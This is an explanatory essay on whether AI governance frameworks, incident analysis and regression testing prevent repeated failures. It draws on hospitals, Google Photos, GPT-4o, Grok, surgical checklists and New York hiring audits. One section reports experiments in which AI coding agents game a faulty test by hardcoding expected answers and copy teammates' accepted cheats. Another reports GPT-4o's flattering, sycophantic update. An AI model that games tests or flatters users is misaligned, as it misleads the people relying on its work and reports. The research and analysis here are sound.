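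One reason may be that most investigators had little preparation. The hospital authority had last run organisation-wide training in root-cause analysis in 2009, and the clinical experts who joined the panels often knew little about safety engineering. Kwok and colleagues rated only the strength of each recommendation, so their study can't show whether the 2% prevented more accidents than the 82%.

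Reviews have reached different conclusions about whether root cause analysis prevents recurrence. *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) found 21 relevant studies, only two of which could to some extent show an improvement in safety. It concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies from US veterans' hospitals, all of which reported improvements after staff carried out the recommendations.

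These results may be compatible. The veterans' hospitals have an unusually well-developed system for investigating accidents, and the ten studies looked at recommendations that staff had put into practice. But all ten were retrospective, and they measured success in different ways. Improvement after an accident can also be misleading. If a hospital averages four retained objects a year and investigates after a year with seven, it should expect about four the next year, an apparent fall of 43%, even if it changes nothing.

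PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019, last reviewed 2024), a primer from a US government health agency, cites another encouraging result from the veterans' hospitals. Those that carried out fewer than four root cause analyses had higher rates of adverse events than those that carried out more. But well-run hospitals might both investigate more and have fewer accidents for other reasons. An organisation therefore has good grounds to look for causes, though the evidence that finding one will prevent the next failure is weak. The preference for stronger actions rests mainly on engineering experience, since Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trials that had tested the process or its solutions.

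### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a Black friend "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label, and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested Google Photos on 40,000 images. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four terms. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) tested the app again with 44 images. It couldn't find baboons or orangutans either, so Google had apparently widened the block. A sample of 44 is too small to estimate an error rate, but it is enough to show that a search for an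 animal in the collection returns nothing.

The block is a strong action under the hospital ranking because it works without anyone having to remember anything. It is also easy to defend. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling apes did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while", since few people need to search for gorillas.

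But the block left the reported causes in place. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few staff to try the feature before launch. Years later, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. The testing caught the error, and Google fixed it before customers could use the feature. Nobody has shown that the two products shared a fault in their data, but blocking a word in the photo app could not have protected the camera's users.

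AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* places the 2015 error in a longer history of racist outputs from Google's image-labelling services. Google says it has since diversified its image collections. This addresses the reported cause more directly than blocking labels does, but users can't judge the result in Photos while the block remains. Collecting better data can also cause harm. In 2019, contractors hired by Google to scan more dark-skinned faces reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

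### OpenAI's flattering model

OpenAI changed how it checks new versions of its models after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see the problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

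One of the training changes suspected of contributing to the failure rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI also looked at why nobody had stopped the release. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company went ahead on the basis of the favourable results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

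Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had an entire section against flattery. A written rule is a weak action, and no test at release measured whether the model obeyed this one.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model in an extra "alpha" phase. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions.

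The new test is the most durable of these changes, provided that a failing score stops a launch. The promise to block a launch based on testers' impressions is weaker, because it depends on managers trusting those impressions when the numbers look good, which they had just failed to do. OpenAI published both posts within days of the failure, so they describe plans rather than results. Neither post sets a target, such as a maximum rate of flattering answers, that outsiders could use to judge whether the plans had worked.

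### When a rejected failure spreads

AI agents that can read one another's work may copy a failure even after someone has caught it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems. One test in each problem was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that simply returned the answer the test expected, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most of the experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' code.

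When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that next saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated.

That experiment had no comparison group of agents who hadn't seen a cheat. In other experiments, between 0% and 44% of agents cheated when the record was empty, depending partly on the instructions, so the 34% can't all be attributed to copying. Another experiment gives clearer evidence because it changed only what the record said about the same cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

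Warnings worked better if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 of 80 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat and 2 of 80 after two warnings. But when the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The hospital ranking may therefore not fully apply to AI agents. A nurse can forget last month's warning, whereas an agent has the warning in front of it while it works, along with any evidence that cheating succeeds.

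The most direct fix would be to correct the faulty test so that honest work can pass. If nobody knows which test is faulty, Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting any warnings to the team before then. Removing rejected cheating attempts from the record might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future research. If one of the lender's agents approved loans without checking incomes, the lender would be wise to reverse the approvals and delete those cases from any notes that its other agents read.

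The results come from one kind of task, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat Vaid had planted. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Keeping a repair in place

Later changes can undo a repair. A *regression test* checks that an old failure has not come back. The lender could keep 300 files from applicants paid in cash, whose incomes staff have checked by hand, and run every new version of its software on them before release. It should also run the test on the faulty version, because if that version passes, the test can't detect the fault.

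OpenAI's sycophancy tests are regression tests for a language model. Testers have to repeat each question, as they do when testing for bias, and set a maximum failure rate. They should also keep some questions hidden from developers and replace them regularly, or the model may end up handling the test questions well and similar ones badly.

A company that rents its model from a vendor needs to run these tests whenever the vendor changes something. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and admitted that its release notes for the April update didn't contain enough information. A lender that had built an advice chatbot on the model could have found it flattering applicants who wanted to borrow too much, even though the lender hadn't changed anything.

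*Version control* means keeping a dated copy of every version, with a record of who changed what and why. For an AI system, the copy has to include the model, its training data, its label, the cut-off, any written instructions and the surrounding code. OpenAI could withdraw its update within a day or so because it still had the earlier version. The lender would also need these records to identify which applicants the faulty version had scored, and to stop a developer rebuilding the model with an old copy of the wage software.

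Regulation can slow repairs. A manufacturer that has to apply for permission each time it improves a medical device has a reason to leave a mediocre model alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of devices that use AI avoid repeated applications by submitting a plan for future changes along with the device, as set out in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

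Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. For example, the maker of software that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every year on images from more hospitals, and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours in any ethnic group than the old one did. Some changes still require a new submission, and using the software to diagnose a different disease would probably be one of them.

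The advantage is that the company commits to a pass mark before it sees the results. However, a plan can only cover changes that someone has thought of, and the company may not foresee how those changes will interact. The lender could adopt the idea even if no regulator requires it. It might let its developers retrain the model on new records as long as the retrained model passes set tests, but require the executive's approval for a new label or cut-off.

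### How the lender would verify its repair

The lender could write its plan as a short table, with one owner for each action.

| Action | Owner and deadline | Process measure | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct how the software reads cash wages | Head of data, 1 March | No misread wages in 300 randomly chosen files | Scores rise for people whose wages the software had understated |
| Train the model to predict failure to repay | Head of modelling, 1 June | The released version uses the new label | Gap in wrongful refusals below two points on 1 October, and every six months after that |
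| Make the release software block models over the two-point limit | Chief risk officer, 1 June | The software blocks a deliberately faulty model | No later version goes into use with an estimated gap over the limit |

A smaller gap in October wouldn't by itself show that the repair worked. A recession might have changed who applies for loans, or a competitor might have attracted many of the applicants whom the old model misjudged. The lender can check for this by scoring the same applicants with the old model too, without acting on those scores. If the gap would also have fallen under the old model, something other than the repair is probably responsible. If the gap is smaller only under the new model, the repair is the likely reason.

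The lender also needs positive evidence that the gap is below two points, not just a test that finds no significant difference. Suppose the true rates are now 8% for group A and 8.5% for group B, and group A supplies four times as many creditworthy applicants. For an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of two points or more with 95% confidence, the number needed from group B is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.085 × 0.915 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 4) ÷ (0.02 − 0.005)²

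This gives about 2,640 people, or a little over three months of applications, so a model released on 1 June could have enough cases by 1 October. If the repair had reduced the gap only to 1.5 points, the lender would need roughly nine times as many people, because the result would be much closer to the limit.

In October the lender would still be estimating who would have repaid, because firmer evidence comes only when the loans end. Until then it can track earlier signs, such as the share of appeals that succeed in each group. It should also check for new harm, since the new label might raise the default rate or lead to worse treatment of older applicants than the old one did.

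If the gap is still three points in October, the owner of the action should reopen the investigation rather than extend the deadline. A branch may still be using the old wage software, which the process measure should show. If staff carried out every action as planned, the investigators probably missed a contributing factor.

### Learning from other organisations' failures

So far the lender has learned only from its own mistakes. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in his 2021 paper *Preventing repeated real world AI failures by cataloging incidents*, exists to spread such lessons more widely. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event. The database can also record how a case develops. Its *Incident 587* covers the photo apps' later failure to label primates, separately from the original error. A developer who read only about the 2015 apology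 might assume that Google had solved the problem.

Sidhu and colleagues note that the database offers several schemes for classifying incidents, but that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. This makes it hard to count, for example, how many incidents began with a badly chosen label. Researchers have tried using language models to suggest possible causes from the reports, but suggestions based on news articles still need checking against the developer's records.

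Sidhu and colleagues also stress that collecting incidents doesn't alone produce learning or reduce risk. Someone has to compare each case with their own system and change something. The lender might ask an analyst to read new entries about credit, hiring and health care every three months, and to write a regression test for any failure that could also happen in the lender's system. An analyst who read about the hospital algorithm would have had a reason to question using early missed payments as a label years before group B complained.

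Organisations could learn the same lessons from near misses before anyone gets hurt. Near misses usually outnumber accidents, and staff may find them easier to discuss because there is no victim to compensate. National Patient Safety Foundation guidance covers these "close calls" as well as accidents. Behrhorst and colleagues add that hospitals can analyse several similar events together to find patterns that would not be visible in a single case.

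AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, and companies have little incentive to publicise mistakes that never reached a customer. Google's staff, for example, caught the fault in the Nest camera during testing, but other makers of security cameras could read about it only because a former Google employee told a reporter.

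## Do frameworks work better than fixing problems as they arise?

The lender's repair plan has three owners, two deadlines and a check every six months. Dealing with complaints as they arrive would take much less work, and a capable manager would settle many of them well. The plan's value depends on whether it prevents enough harm to justify the extra work.

A fair test would compare two organisations that spend the same amount, one following steps agreed in advance and the other employing capable people to handle each problem as it arises. Comparing a well-run framework with a careless manager would unfairly favour the framework. Spending should be equal because organisations that adopt a framework also tend to hire specialists and buy monitoring tools, which could reduce harm without any written procedure.

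### Five claims to test

People who recommend frameworks are usually making several claims at once. Some could be true and others false, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about organisations with a framework | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They find harms before people are hurt | Staff discover a larger share of all known faults before release | Teams list many harms but miss the ones that occur |
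| They settle priorities and authority before a crisis | Less time passes between the first warning and containment, and fewer launches break the organisation's own limits | Managers waive the limits whenever a launch is urgent |
| They respond consistently | Outside reviewers find that similar cases had similar outcomes | Outcomes vary as much as before, or staff repeat the same bad response |
| They keep records that reveal patterns | Staff connect related complaints sooner and trace more of them to a shared cause | Journalists or customers still spot the patterns first |
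| They check whether repairs held | The same failure returns less often over several years of similar use | Staff complete every check and failures return just as often |

The claim about records is the easiest to accept. If the lender didn't record how applicants receive their wages, nobody could discover that its complaints came mostly from people paid in cash. But records only help if someone reads them. Consistency is less useful than it sounds, because a system can consistently make the same error, as the lender's software did when it understated cash wages.

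At least one case is awkward for the claim about authority. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though it had a written rule against flattery and expert testers had felt uneasy. The longest record on whether repairs last comes from root-cause analysis in hospitals, where the results are mixed.

### Research on AI frameworks

Recent research on AI frameworks mostly examines whether organisations adopt them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the NIST framework as widely adopted, while *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that more organisations know about it than use it. Neither finding concerns harm, and even a survey showing that every bank in a country had adopted the framework would not show whether applicants were better off.

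The second of these papers also tried to find out where adoption fails. Language models played employees in different roles applying the NIST framework to two underwriting systems, a conventional risk model and an assistant based on a language model. The framework was more useful in some roles than in others, partly because a person's authority affected whether their work informed a decision and led to a correction. Bank supervisors have long said the same about critics who lack influence. But simulated employees don't have real bosses or bonuses, so real companies still need to be studied.

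Neither this work nor Popchanovska and colleagues' study of media-reported responses compares harm in organisations that adopted a framework with harm in organisations that didn't. As of December 2026, there seems to be no direct measurement showing that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or anything similar reduces harm from AI.

Counting incidents would be a poor way to compare frameworks with fixing problems as they arise. Suppose two lenders each have ten faults a year. The first monitors its model closely and finds eight, while the second learns of two from customer complaints. The lender that monitors closely would appear to be doing four times worse, even though both have the same number of faults. Definitions also differ, as Sidhu and colleagues found, so one company may record as a customer complaint what another records as an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident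 monitoring* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who might use such data, warns that so little data exists that judging trends may take longer than practitioners can wait.

In a better study, a banking group with 40 subsidiaries could introduce the same framework in all of them over two years, in random order, while one outside team measured wrongful refusals everywhere by the same method. The subsidiaries still waiting would show what would have happened without the framework. If the group also gave them the same extra money as the subsidiaries using the framework, to spend as they liked, the study could separate the effect of the framework from the effect of the budget.

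### What happened with surgical checklists

Surgeons have much better data, partly because deaths are easy to count. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies and a count of sponges. The checklist is much narrower than an AI framework, but like one, it is a written procedure that people agree on before anything goes wrong.

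Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement.

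Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied the adoption of checklists across the province. The Ontario government had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The study compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before the hospitals adopted checklists with 106,370 afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
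|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have saved lives. A fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the second group of patients, and the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half.

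Ontario's patients may have faced less risk to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Six in ten went home the same day, and a fifth had eye operations. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell most in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. Each of the eight had a local leader, its managers' support and a visit from the researchers, who also pointed out weaknesses in its existing practice. Even so, staff carried out all six tracked safety measures for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. Ontario required no formal team training, yet its hospitals' reported overall compliance never fell below 98% after the first three months. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial that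 The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) summarises.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell for those patients but not for the rest. Teams are more likely to skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, and the researchers think that probably explains much of the difference. The result therefore doesn't prove that checklists work when people use them properly.

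Defenders of the checklist also objected that Ontario's results were measured too soon, since the second set of operations began only three months after each hospital started using it. A longer Scottish study, summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covered hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 and linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, which makes a general rise in the quality of care a less likely explanation. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the checklist.

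Pooling the studies doesn't settle whether the surgical checklist works. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses that all linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but rated overall confidence in their results as "critically low". Most of the underlying studies were observational.

The hospitals' experience suggests that a written procedure can reduce harm if people are trained to use it and do so, but that ordering everyone to adopt one may achieve much less. An AI company that tells every team to fill in a risk register within days is taking an approach closer to Ontario's than to that of the eight hospitals.

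### Safety management in aviation

AI frameworks more closely resemble the safety management systems that many airlines must have. These systems make named managers responsible for safety and set procedures for identifying hazards, reducing risks, investigating incidents and monitoring results.

In *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Thomas (2012) looked for evidence that these systems work. Of 2,009 articles, 37 were relevant, and only three of those concerned aviation. One of the 37 was a randomised trial, and it did not measure safety outcomes. Most of the others compared companies at a single time or relied on staff to rate their own employer's safety.

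The better results came from factories and chemical plants, where two studies found significantly lower accident rates in companies with a certified system. The accidents were mainly injuries to workers. Evidence on rare disasters was weaker. In one European study, scores from a standard safety audit did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous material. An American study found no real relationship between a company's everyday safety record and its rare catastrophes. Thomas concludes that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. This conclusion is fair for workplace injuries, but the review contains little evidence to support it for plane crashes.

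The question is very hard to answer because accidents are rare. Suppose a country has one fatal crash per million flights, and a new system halves that rate. Researchers would need data from roughly 45 million flights before the change and 45 million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a million flights a year, the study would take 90 years, and the aircraft, engines and training would also change in that time. Transport Canada (2017) faced this problem after about a decade of applying such rules to aviation, shipping and railways. Accident rates had fallen even though traffic had grown, but the department could not link the decline directly to the rules.

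The benefits of a framework are less obvious than those of a parachute. Almost everyone who jumps from an aircraft without a parachute dies, whereas plenty of companies without a framework go for years without a serious failure. This limits how far frameworks can rely on the old joke Thomas mentions, that nobody has run a randomised trial of the parachute, which means that some protections are too obviously useful to need one. A company can also have a framework on paper without applying it properly. The ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* is examining these systems at airlines because several recent investigations found significant problems with how operators set them up and used them.

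An AI model that handles 100,000 loan applications a year makes enough mistakes that a careful study could show within months whether a framework reduces them, provided that someone can identify the mistakes. Catastrophes caused by highly capable models may never be common enough to study this way, so anyone who recommends a framework for preventing them has to rely on reasoning, near misses and smaller failures.

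### Grok's repeated failures

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X, has failed in public several times since early 2025. The company's explanations let readers ask whether it was fixing new problems or the same one each time.

| Date | What Grok did | The company's explanation | Announced response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Unauthorised change to its instructions | Reversed the change |
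| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Unauthorised change to its instructions | Publish the instructions, prevent edits without review, monitor answers day and night |
| July 2025 | Posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | A code update that brought back old instructions | Removed the old code, restructured the system, published the new instructions |
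| March 2026 | Wrote racist posts when users prompted it | Under investigation when reported | Investigation by X |
| August 2026 | Answered in gibberish | Temporary bug | Fixed the bug |

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed each of the first two failures on an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives with every conversation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the May change had bypassed the company's review process. The February edit had been undone, but three months later an employee could still change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval.

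After the May incident, xAI promised a stronger review, and nothing in its account of the July incident suggests that anyone evaded it. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to related code went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and affected Grok for 16 hours. Staff noticed the bad posts the next morning and ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find which parts were responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the lines they identified, including instructions to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering and to reply "just like a human". Grok's answers to extremist posts tended to be extremist too.

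This was good investigative work, and xAI published the result within five days. It also supports fixing problems as they arise, since a small team quickly found the lines responsible. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI called the failure an isolated incident and blamed the instructions rather than the underlying language model. "Isolated" is defensible if the cause was the particular piece of old code. It is much less so if the cause was that new instructions could reach millions of people before anyone had tested Grok's answers, because the July failure would then be of the same kind as those in February and May.

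How a failure is described affects which fix is chosen. A rule against unauthorised edits could have stopped the first two failures, but not one caused by an ordinary code update. Testing every new version on a few hundred provocative posts, and blocking its release if the answers were bad, would probably have caught the July failure. It might also have caught the May failure if employees couldn't skip the test. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders criticise them, but it doesn't stop a bad version going live.

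The later failures fit this pattern less well. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools after users had made sexualised pictures of real people from their photographs. The problem was which requests Grok would carry out, and it could occur without anyone changing Grok's instructions. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), a machine-written summary, doesn't give a cause for the March posts, and their similarity to the July posts isn't enough to show that the same fault had returned. The gibberish in August mainly affected the Grok Lite website, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), and looks like an unrelated malfunction.

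The sequence, mostly its first three cases, therefore gives some support to the claim that quick fixes leave causes in place, but it is weak evidence that a framework would have done better. xAI already had a review process and had published a draft risk management framework in February 2025, aimed mainly at malicious use and loss of control. Companies with more developed frameworks, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also had embarrassing failures in the same period. Nobody has counted failures per million conversations at each company, and people will notice failures more often in a chatbot that posts in public than in one that talks to users privately.

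### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make one part of a framework compulsory through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

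The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selected 40% of men and 30% of women, women would have an impact ratio of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require the employer to change anything after a bad result, or the auditor to look for a cause.

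For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some used no such tool and others could decide that theirs fell outside the legal definition. The title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

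The city's enforcement did little to help. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had also relied largely on complaints, but rejected candidates have little way of knowing that a tool was involved, let alone that nobody had audited it.

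These findings show that employers barely used the procedure. Nobody has measured whether hiring became fairer at those that complied, so New York's experience doesn't show whether bias audits work. The policy still failed, because a framework that depends on employers volunteering for scrutiny will mostly reach those with little to hide.

Legal rewards can produce paper compliance too. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. A company could have had a good reason to adopt either text even if it expected no reduction in harm. A regulator could respond by inspecting results as well as documents, for example by giving the lender 300 test applications of the regulator's own instead of asking whether the lender has a testing policy.

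### False confidence and cost

Compliance that exists only on paper wastes money, but a framework can also do harm by making people less careful. Suppose loan officers with no formal check catch 40% of a lending model's mistakes, so 60% reach applicants. The lender then adds a release test that removes 30% of the mistakes. The officers trust the test and relax, catching only 10% of what remains, so the share reaching applicants rises to 63%. If the test had removed half of the mistakes, the share would have fallen to 45%, even with the officers equally relaxed.

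A mediocre check can be worse than none, depending on how people react to it. Planting known errors is a good protection because it shows whether people are still checking carefully. If a lender slips 50 faulty files into its officers' work each month and they catch only five, it learns that they aren't checking carefully. Reports to managers should also state what a test doesn't cover, since managers can easily assume that a system that passed a test for accuracy is also fair.

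A framework costs small firms more per decision, because much of its cost is fixed. If the invented lender spends $200,000 a year on its framework, that comes to $2 for each of its 100,000 applications. A lender with 2,000 applications would pay $100 each for the same framework. It would also learn less, because with the same mix of applicants it would see only about 200 creditworthy people from group B a year. It would need more than four years to collect the 880 required to tell an error rate of 12% from one of 8%.

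That is a good argument against copying a large bank's procedures, but not against having any. In a few hours a month, a small lender can name one person who may switch the model off, keep a single log of complaints and overrides, and set a date to check each repair. Its contract can require the vendor to handle the statistics, since the vendor could pool results from all its customers. The effort should also depend on how much the system can harm people, so a two-person company whose model advises on insulin doses needs to do more than keep a log.

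### When to improvise

Frameworks are slow to cover new kinds of failure, because people have to notice the failure, agree on a procedure and persuade others to follow it. US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance for a similar reason. Improvised responses work better when harm is spreading, the problem is unfamiliar and the action is easy to reverse. OpenAI's staff were right to change GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night instead of waiting for a committee. If the change had made things worse, they could have undone it in minutes.

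An ad hoc fix is also enough for many small, one-off errors. Suppose a full investigation costs the lender $5,000 and has a one in ten chance of uncovering a wider fault. The investigation is worth doing only if that fault would cause more than $50,000 of harm. If a clerk mistypes one applicant's postcode, the clerk should correct it, and the lender needs only to log the correction so that it can check whether similar errors are common.

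Aviation has more written procedures than almost any other industry, but it explicitly allows for judgement. In an emergency, US rules let the pilot in command depart from the flight rules without permission, as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards.

The lender could adopt the same arrangement. Any staff member on duty could pause the model or send its decisions to loan officers without asking anyone, as long as they first saved a copy of the system and recorded what they did. The emergency measure would lapse after 14 days unless the model's owner renewed it, so it couldn't become permanent by default. During that time, someone who hadn't made the emergency decision would look for the cause. If staff used the same improvised measure three times in a year, the lender would either write it into the procedure or change the system so that nobody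 needed it.
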